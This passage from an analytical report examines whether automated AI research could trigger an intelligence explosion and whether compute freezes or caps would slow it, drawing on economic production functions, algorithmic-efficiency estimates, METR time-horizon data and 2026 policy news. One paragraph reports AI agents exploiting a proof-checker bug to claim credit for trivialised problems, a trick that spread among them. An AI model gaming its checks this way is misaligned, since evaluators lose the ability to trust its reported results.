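If an intelligence explosion is unlikely, a policy to prevent one would impose costs for nothing. Genewein and colleagues cite the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI may be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. Genewein and colleagues do not take a side. They list obstacles to progress beyond human-level AI together with what might overcome them, including the following:

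| What could slow progress | What could overcome it |
|---|---|
| Companies run out of good training data | Data from simulations and from the models' own work |
| New discoveries become harder to make | Many more AI researchers, with better hypotheses |
| Tests cannot measure superhuman ability | AI systems that help create and run new tests |
| Models cannot form concepts beyond those humans have given them | Large groups of AI systems, or new ways of learning |
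| Governments or the public slow AI down | Economic pressure and international rivalry |

Discoveries get harder to make over time. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. A company with AI researchers could run 20 times as many within hours by taking compute from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the growing difficulty of discoveries may be only a minor obstacle, although the additional AI researchers would still need to run experiments.

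Testing may be a more persistent problem. In one study, a group of AI agents was working on mathematical conjectures when one found a bug in the automatic proof checker. The bug let the agent rewrite a difficult problem as a trivial one and still get credit for solving it. The trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If automated AI research rewarded tricks like this, useful progress could stall, but the systems would also be learning to deceive their evaluators, which might be dangerous.

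The last row of the table weakens the case for doing nothing. People who expect institutions to slow AI anyway are relying partly on public opposition and regulation, so they cannot cite that expectation as a reason to reject regulation.

Chan and colleagues point to further delays outside AI research. Even a superhuman AI system would have to wait for scientific experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval before its ideas affected the world. But these delays may slow protective measures more than they slow harm. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. The same delays also weaken the argument about lost cures, since a short pause in AI research may matter little for a treatment that must wait years for trials and factories.

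Genewein and colleagues conclude that progress might continue to accelerate and that nobody yet knows how much these obstacles will matter. That uncertainty is a good argument against an immediate halt, but a weaker one against preparing to slow down, because preparing sacrifices much less than halting if the explosion never comes.

### The American government and Nvidia's former chief executive

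The Trump administration has shown no interest in a slowdown. In September 2026, two days after Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

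Garekar writes that Trump and his allies consider the companies' warnings overblown or self-serving. The companies' own proposals may be self-serving, but the strictest proposals, which would severely cut the companies' research compute, come from outside the industry.

Trump repeated his opposition on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the same remark with the words "globalist regulation". The second version seems to reject international rules in particular, but in both he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which would include domestic limits on research.

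His administration does use compute policy against China. Days before the speech, it moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. It also accepts some oversight of American companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December, companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. None of the commitments listed in the article would limit how fast the companies develop AI.

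As chief executive of Nvidia, Jensen Huang was the most prominent opponent of a slowdown among company leaders. In September, he called for AI development "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he also said speed should not mean releasing unsafe products. But an intelligence explosion could begin with models that a company uses only internally, so safe products would not be enough to prevent one.

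*Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts Huang's September claim that there was zero risk of AI ending the world by 2030 with his advice a few weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible if he meant that a company in trouble should slow down while the rest of the industry continued. Huang also had a commercial interest in avoiding limits on compute, which would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. By November he was no longer chief executive, though Business Standard credits him with an outsized role in shaping the White House's approach to AI.

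## Whether more AI researchers would still need more computing power

A company that automated its research could have millions of AI researchers but only a limited number of chips on which to test their ideas. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion think the shortage of chips would hold the researchers back. Nobody can work out in advance which training method is best, so researchers have to run experiments, and each new improvement takes more experiments as the easier improvements run out. Others think such a large workforce would find ways to learn more from the same compute. If the sceptics are right, freezing a company's compute would also cap the speed of its automated research; otherwise, the company could keep accelerating on the chips it had.

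### A ceiling on the speed of research

Both sides use a formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function, which calculates an output from its inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how readily one input can replace the other. Economists often convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ).

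If ρ is below 0, and σ therefore below 1, the inputs are complements, so adding more of only one raises output by less and less, toward a limit. If ρ is above 0, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's argument that a value like this would make a software explosion end early.

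To see why, suppose K, L and Y all equal 1 today and the two inputs have equal weight, so α is 0.5. As labour grows, L^−0.4 shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, and Y approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. The company's research could therefore never go more than about 5.7 times as fast as today, however many researchers it added. Halving the experimental compute would halve this ceiling to about 2.8.

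The table compares this case with one in which the inputs substitute easily for each other. Each figure is the pace of progress as a multiple of today's.

| Research labour (today = 1) | ρ = −0.4, today's compute | ρ = −0.4, half the compute | ρ = 0.4, today's compute | ρ = 0.4, half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 26 | 23 |
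| 1,000 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 206 | 199 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 2.8 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

With a thousand times today's labour, losing half the experimental compute slows the company by almost half if ρ is −0.4, but by only about 4% if ρ is 0.4.

The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute, which nobody has measured for AI research. With ρ still at −0.4, the ceiling would be about 20 if α were 0.3 and 2.4 if α were 0.7.

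The table changes only the compute for experiments. If a government halved all of a company's research compute, the company would also lose half its AI workers. In this formula, halving both inputs halves the output whatever the value of ρ. (Progress would slow by somewhat less if the researchers had been duplicating one another's work.)

The value of ρ matters more under a freeze, when the number of AI workers can keep growing while the chips stay the same. If ρ is below 0, research eventually approaches the ceiling and progress stops accelerating.

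### What four companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It assumes that a company chooses the cheapest combination of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company buys more of it per employee, and the size of that increase indicates how well compute can replace people. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads to 2% more compute per employee.

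Whitfill and Wu also worked out how σ affects whether an explosion could happen with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort. If σ is below 1, the shortage of compute limits what extra AI researchers can add. Progress could then explode only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could also have produced an explosion. They find this fairly implausible.

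They got opposite results depending on how they measured compute. With raw compute as the input, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute would be good substitutes and there would be no ceiling. σ was −0.10 when they instead used the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its frontier models. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

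The difference comes from an assumption about how large a useful experiment must be. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of research compute and its frontier model takes 100 units to train, so it can run ten full-size experiments. If both quantities grow tenfold, it can still run only ten. The extra compute greatly helps researchers who can learn what they need from small runs, but it doesn't help those who need runs close to the frontier.

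Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests they were substituting compute for people. But frontier models grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies need experiments of that size, they were spending a growing share on something that had become more expensive relative to wages, which suggests they could not replace it with labour.

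Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The data for raw compute are better. But accounting for the size of frontier models completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

The data are weak in either case, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute that year on experiments and other preparatory work as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption is a particular problem for the version with near-frontier experiments, because it makes the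 number of those experiments constant.

The headcounts include product and operations staff. For many of the companies and years, Whitfill and Wu had to estimate wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and they partly guessed which chips each company was using.

The paper reports similar results from several checks, which is true for the frontier version. For raw compute, however, an alternative calculation of chip prices lowers σ to 0.89. Because this is below 1, the pace of research would have a ceiling, but at equal weights that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace, which is too high to be reassuring. Restricting the data to 2020 and later gives a σ of 1.49, with a margin of error that includes values below 1.

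Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. This would be expensive, so a company could instead ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, and how much with twice the compute. Their answers would be less reliable than an experiment, but these managers have practical experience choosing between researchers and compute.

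### Reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

Forethought reports that estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these estimates imply a maximum research pace of about 2 to 100 times today's. Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would put the maximum at 32 times today's pace or higher.

Its most important reason is that companies can improve AI in several ways and will choose whichever needs the least compute. They could learn from smaller experiments, design better ones, stop unpromising runs early, or build better tools around existing models. In the formula, every method needs compute in the same way. But if even one method needs little compute, a company with plenty of AI researchers can concentrate on that method.

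The low estimates also imply a low ceiling on how fast AI software can improve. If ρ were −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make it improve six times as fast as today. Forethought considers any ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, but concedes that accepting a low ceiling is a viable position. Neither side has observed research with close to that much labour, so this part of the dispute rests on intuition.

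Another argument is that the number of experiments can grow during a software explosion even though experimental compute stays fixed. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the size of frontier models matter, and that better algorithms do not increase the number of these because frontier models grow more capable too.

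Forethought replies that if near-frontier experiments were indispensable, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips over the past decade, so companies can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that small experiments would be enough, since the experiments kept getting larger in absolute terms throughout the decade.

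The economic estimates also come from conditions unlike those of an intelligence explosion. They typically compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. They measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. In a survey Forethought cites, the median estimate from eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

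Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise production around whatever they have most of. Forethought thinks AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks. They might be able to assign work and rewrite code that quickly, but they would still have to wait for any experiments needed to test the new arrangement.

Forethought's example of labour replacing compute entirely is less persuasive. In it, an unlimited number of AI researchers could in principle do an experiment's calculations in their heads. But AI researchers run on chips, so they would need far more compute to do the calculations this way than to run the experiment.

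Forethought concludes that a shortage of compute is unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. Under its formula, the shortage may begin to limit the speedup fairly early. With a thousand times today's labour, research would go about 32 times as fast if ρ were 0, but only about 10 times as fast if ρ were −0.2. With 100,000 times the labour, it would go about 316 and 20 times as fast, respectively. Even the lower speeds would leave governments very little time, so other limits would still be needed if there were a ceiling in Forethought's preferred range.

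Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. It calls the analysis a rough research note and says it is less confident in it than in its other work.

### Efficiency gains that need large training runs

Even if AI researchers needed few experiments, their discoveries might help less if training compute stayed fixed, because some methods, like the transformer, bring larger gains in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of past progress came from such methods.

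Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from the older LSTM design, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, the researchers could explain only about a 76-fold gain.

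Much of the missing progress appeared at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and found that the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a fairly low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend continued up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical size of a notable training run in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352.

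Developers had also been making their models too large for the amount of training data. Correcting this balance reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale, and this benefit, too, grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be just 20-fold.

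Measured efficiency can rise every year without any new discovery. If a company keeps using the same type of transformer in ever larger runs, its advantage over an LSTM of the same size keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this apparent progress would be about 63% a year for a recent type of transformer. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models would have a constant twofold advantage and show no progress. If training compute stopped growing, this part of the yearly gain would stop immediately.

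New discoveries might also become harder to recognise. A method that brings little benefit in a small trial can be very valuable in a large run, and researchers who could run only small trials might discard it. This supports the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which research needs near-frontier experiments. It also weakens Forethought's argument based on the past decade, when progress continued while those experiments became scarcer. Some of that progress may have come from larger training runs.

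Gundlach and colleagues based these conclusions on very small models. The largest had 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. The estimate of 3,360 therefore depends on a long extrapolation, and a small error in the trend for LSTMs could change it a lot. Developers have also spent much less time learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

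The study ends in 2023 and covers only the main stage of training, so it leaves out the reasoning models developed since, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although these models also cost more to run. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find more improvements of this kind.

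Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding that past progress favoured large training runs, but see two possible explanations for it. One is that better algorithms may generally need more compute to be useful. In the extreme case, capability would eventually stop improving if training compute stayed fixed, however good the algorithms became. The other is that developers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they were planning larger runs. A company with fixed compute would instead have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

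If good algorithms generally need scale, a limit on training compute would slow software progress for as long as the limit lasted. If researchers can instead shift to algorithms that don't need scale, progress might slow at first and then recover as they adapted, perhaps quickly if AI systems were doing the research.

### How many researchers can work at once

Extra researchers help only if they can do different things at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that earlier models of automated research place no limit on how many researchers can do this. In those models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already billions.

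Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them, and repeat this several times. AI research has similar sequences, since many steps in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner.

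Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from each other's results, and combine what they find. AI researchers may be much better at this than people, since a new copy can start with everything its predecessors know. But copies of the same model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

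In Trammell's model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology for using them in parallel. If this technology improves as fast as research inputs grow, an explosion can happen as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it improves much more slowly, automation may speed up research without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still expects that automating research will probably lead to an explosion, but he considers forecasts of its timing incomplete because this factor has barely been studied.

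He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to find the point at which extra agents add little. One suitable problem is the NanoGPT contest, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR has used it for a related test, which Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. For people, each further 1% of speed cost about $2,500 in labour. The test suggests that current agents quickly exhaust the easy improvements, although the agents' figures come from a single run and more capable systems might keep finding improvements for longer.

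A limit on how many AI researchers can work productively in parallel would slow an intelligence explosion, but it could also make restricting compute less effective. Suppose a company could run a million AI researchers but use only 100,000 of them productively. If a government halved the company's chips, the company could still run 500,000, more than it could use. The government would have to cut compute by more than 90% to reduce the number of productive researchers, though a smaller cut would still slow research if it reduced the number of useful experiments.

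If research had to wait for long sequences of calculations, a company might gain more from replacing its chips with faster ones than from adding more of the same. A cap on total FLOP would allow this as long as the company gave up enough of its old chips. A government that wanted to slow such research might therefore have to restrict new chip designs as well as total capacity, as MIRI's agreement would.

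### How revenue pays for more compute

If experiments do impose a limit, a company can raise it by buying more chips. It can pay for them with revenue from the models it has already built. This revenue loop operates alongside the software loop.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two loops overcomes the increasing difficulty of new discoveries. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, or growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. This is not a literal forecast, but it suggests that a small amount of automation elsewhere in the economy could matter a great deal. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if AI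 takes over further tasks quickly enough.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a single company instead of the whole economy, with the company's revenue in place of national output. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the software loop has a strength of 0.6, spending revenue on larger training runs adds 0.3, and spending it on experiments and AI workers adds 0.2. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates, although the software loop alone would be too weak.

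If a government stopped the company from acquiring more compute, only the software loop, with its strength of 0.6, would remain. AI would keep improving, but the acceleration would no longer sustain itself. If the software loop had a strength of 1.2 instead, progress would still accelerate after the freeze. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, the software loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger. A freeze on chips would therefore be most valuable before the loop became strong enough to do so.

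The revenue loop also gives governments more time. A company can put better software to work within days or weeks, but it has to earn or borrow money, order chips and wait for a data centre. A limit can stop the process at any of these stages. Local opposition is already stopping some data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. The companies may build elsewhere, so the cancellations probably reduce their total compute by less than those projects would have provided.

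A limit on investment would act earlier in the loop. It could slow construction considerably, because AI companies still rely heavily on investors. But it would have less effect on a company that already earned enough to pay for its own compute. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly twice its compute bill, although it had other costs to cover. A cap on the compute a company may own or rent would apply however the company got the money.

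Limiting only the compute used for research could even strengthen the revenue loop. Under the AI Futures Project's fixed shares, a company would have more compute for serving customers. If there were enough demand, it would earn more and could buy more chips. The compute it was allowed to use for research would then also grow faster, unless the government capped the company's total compute.

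## How fast capability is compounding, and how much of it comes from computing power

A freeze on chips prevents only the progress that new chips would have brought. The size of that effect depends on how fast AI is improving and how much of the improvement comes from more compute rather than better methods. Companies publish little about either, so most figures are outside estimates.

### Compute and chips

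Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates of growth. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The world's stock of AI chips grows more slowly, about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If both trends continued, the share of the world's chips needed for a leading training run would double about every two years. Unless runs take longer, growth in training compute must eventually slow to match growth in the chip stock. Nobody outside the AI companies can tell whether it already has, because there is little information on the training compute of models released since 2024.

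Larger projects take longer to plan and build, which Epoch AI gave in 2025 as another reason to expect slower growth. Its best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer construction times would delay it to around 2035. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and had shown no such slowdown by the autumn of 2026.

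### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines models' results on many tests into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute raises the score by about 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a gain equivalent to a roughly twelvefold increase in effective compute. A model that gains ten points can pass harder tests, but nobody can say how many times as useful it has become, because a point has no fixed meaning outside the index.

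METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the measure, put OpenAI's o1 at 39 minutes and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

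The original test then ran out of tasks that were hard enough. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Such tasks are expensive because someone has to time people doing them. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the tasks METR added as more open-ended and estimated to take people far longer. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about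 a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

In 2025, METR's simple extrapolation from o1 gave a one-month horizon in 2029. At the newer rate, going from a working week to a working month would take only about seven months, so the one-month horizon would arrive in 2027. The newest values are less certain than the earlier ones because they partly depend on estimates of how long the added tasks take people.

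A company also cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon to a model. METR (2026) explained in January that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, while the horizon is based on a 50% success rate. The horizon would also be shorter for the work of top engineers at AI companies, because they would be faster than the skilled professionals who set the human times.

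### How fast methods are improving

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so analysts usually measure how much models have improved, subtract the improvement that extra training compute would explain, and attribute the rest to better methods.

Cunningham and colleagues survey estimates of the yearly gain, including a threefold gain from Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024 and a tenfold gain from Ho in 2026. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate a 3.5-fold gain in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The lowest estimates are based on Gundlach and colleagues' work on training runs of different sizes. The table's last column shows how much of the growth in effective compute would come from physical compute if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year.

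| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of growth from physical compute |
|---|---|---|
| Main training stage, small runs | 1.5-fold | 79% |
| Main training stage, frontier-size runs | 2.5-fold | 62% |
| Main training stage, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 58% |
| All stages, measured by time horizon | 3.5-fold | 55% |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 40% |

The estimates differ partly because they count different improvements. Estimates limited to the main training stage leave out post-training, which has contributed much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. The estimates also depend on the level of performance being matched. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, but matching GPT-2 has long been easy, and methods may have improved faster for harder tasks. Finally, efficiency is estimated as the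 progress that compute does not explain, so errors in the compute figures also distort the efficiency estimates. This affects the newest estimates most, since compute data have been poor since 2024.

Whitfill and colleagues' calculation shows how sensitive the result is. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. They estimate that a 1% increase in effective compute raises the horizon by about 0.45%, so effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year to sustain that. If training compute accounts for a factor of about 4, methods account for the remaining factor of 3.5. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

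With a doubling time of 3.6 months and the same growth in compute, the formula would show methods improving about 40-fold a year. That may be too high, because the 0.45% comes from two families of 2024 models, and newer models may gain more from each unit of compute. The same method can give 3.5-fold or 40-fold depending on which horizon trend it uses, so a very high estimate need not reflect a large number of new discoveries.

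The shares in the table also understate how much progress depends on compute, because researchers find many of the better methods by running experiments, which use compute. If every better method required additional experiments, slower growth in compute would eventually slow progress from better methods as well as progress from compute itself.

### What slower growth in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues make that assumption in the closest available forecast of the effect of a compute slowdown. In their model, the time horizon depends only on effective training compute, and better methods come only from experimental compute. The model allows further improvements to become harder to find. Research labour is never the limiting factor, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference.

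Once compute has grown at a steady rate for some time, these assumptions lead to a simple rule:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The factor γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. The ratio λ/β is the equivalent of r, the returns to research effort, with experimental compute as the input instead of labour. The paper uses 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.9. A company that doubles its compute will therefore nearly double its models' time horizon, with about half of the gain coming from larger training runs and half from more experiments. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too, so a doubling that took seven months takes 14.

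The rule requires γ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025, when its compute and its models' horizons both grew at steady rates. They also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in a family share methods but differ in training compute. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for how developers had balanced model size and data. However, the gains from compute levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

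For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as the press had reported them in September 2025. Compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The resulting delays are measured against the seven-month trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, completed half the time | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, completed half the time | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
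| One-month tasks, completed 80% of the time | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, completed half the time, if gains from compute diminish | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them would happen after the slowdown begins. The last row uses a version of the model in which the levelling off continues, which raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a pattern that is barely visible in the data.

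The slowdown in this forecast has a financial cause, and compute keeps growing throughout. A cap could stop that growth completely. Suppose a cap did so while methods were improving 3.5-fold a year, and that every doubling of efficiency halved the rate of further improvement (a β of 1). By the paper's equations, the horizon would grow about 1.4-fold in the first year and 2.3-fold over four years. If the horizon instead kept doubling every seven months, it would grow 3.3-fold in one year and more than 100-fold in four. If these assumptions held, a freeze would be extremely effective at slowing progress.

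But the model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues say it is accurate only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins. When they added human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Human staff make little difference because their numbers grow slowly. If AI systems made effective research labour grow tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, the same formula would give a reduction of a little over a quarter. The true reduction would probably be larger because those AI systems run on chips, so a compute slowdown would also slow the growth of their numbers.

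Progress has been faster than the forecast's model allows for. If task horizons had kept doubling every seven months, AI models would have reached one-week tasks around 2028, but GPT-6 Astra reached them in 2026. If horizons now double twice as fast, then under the rule compute should also be growing twice as fast as before. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. The cause may be AI assistance, or training methods that get more out of each unit of compute.

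The delays also depend on when the slowdown starts. If the 3.6-month trend continued, models could complete one-month tasks in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown, so the four-year delay would disappear. A government that wanted to delay that milestone would have to restrict compute sooner.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Slower compute growth would also matter less if AI research could keep accelerating without more compute or staff. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful better models would have to be for this to happen.

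Suppose a new model scores one ECI point more than the last and makes AI research 15% more productive. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency are both estimated to have been tripling each year, so 15% more effort eventually yields about 15% more efficiency. That gain corresponds to roughly one ECI point, so the next model scores another point higher. If each point raises research productivity by more than 15%, the acceleration sustains itself.

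They estimate the actual value from a survey in which Anthropic engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. They assume that AI gave little or no help in February 2025 and spread the increase over the 16 points gained since then. Because 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, each point gained would lead to only about 0.6 further points, which is too little for a self-sustaining acceleration.

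The 15% threshold is uncertain. If efficiency were growing tenfold a year, as in Ho's 2026 estimate, while research effort tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort and efficiency were both growing tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%. The calculation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale of training, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict.

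The 9% figure depends on people's impressions of their own productivity. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of answering them accurately. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which over 16 points would be only about 2 to 4% per point. The calculation also mixes two models, taking the fourfold figure from the report on Mythos Preview and the 16 points from the gain of Opus 4.8. Even a true fourfold gain for engineers would raise total research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs compute.

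The gain per ECI point may nevertheless have risen recently above the 9% average. AI helped little in early 2025, when one influential trial found that it slowed programmers down, so most of the benefit came from later points. The Indian Express reports that employees' estimates of their own productivity gain doubled within a few months to a factor of 12, the figure METR treated as very weak evidence. If the newer model scored fewer than five ECI points above its predecessor, a true doubling would mean a gain of more than 15% per point.

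Evidence other than self-reports also suggests a rise. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, while Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a self-sustaining acceleration could begin soon.

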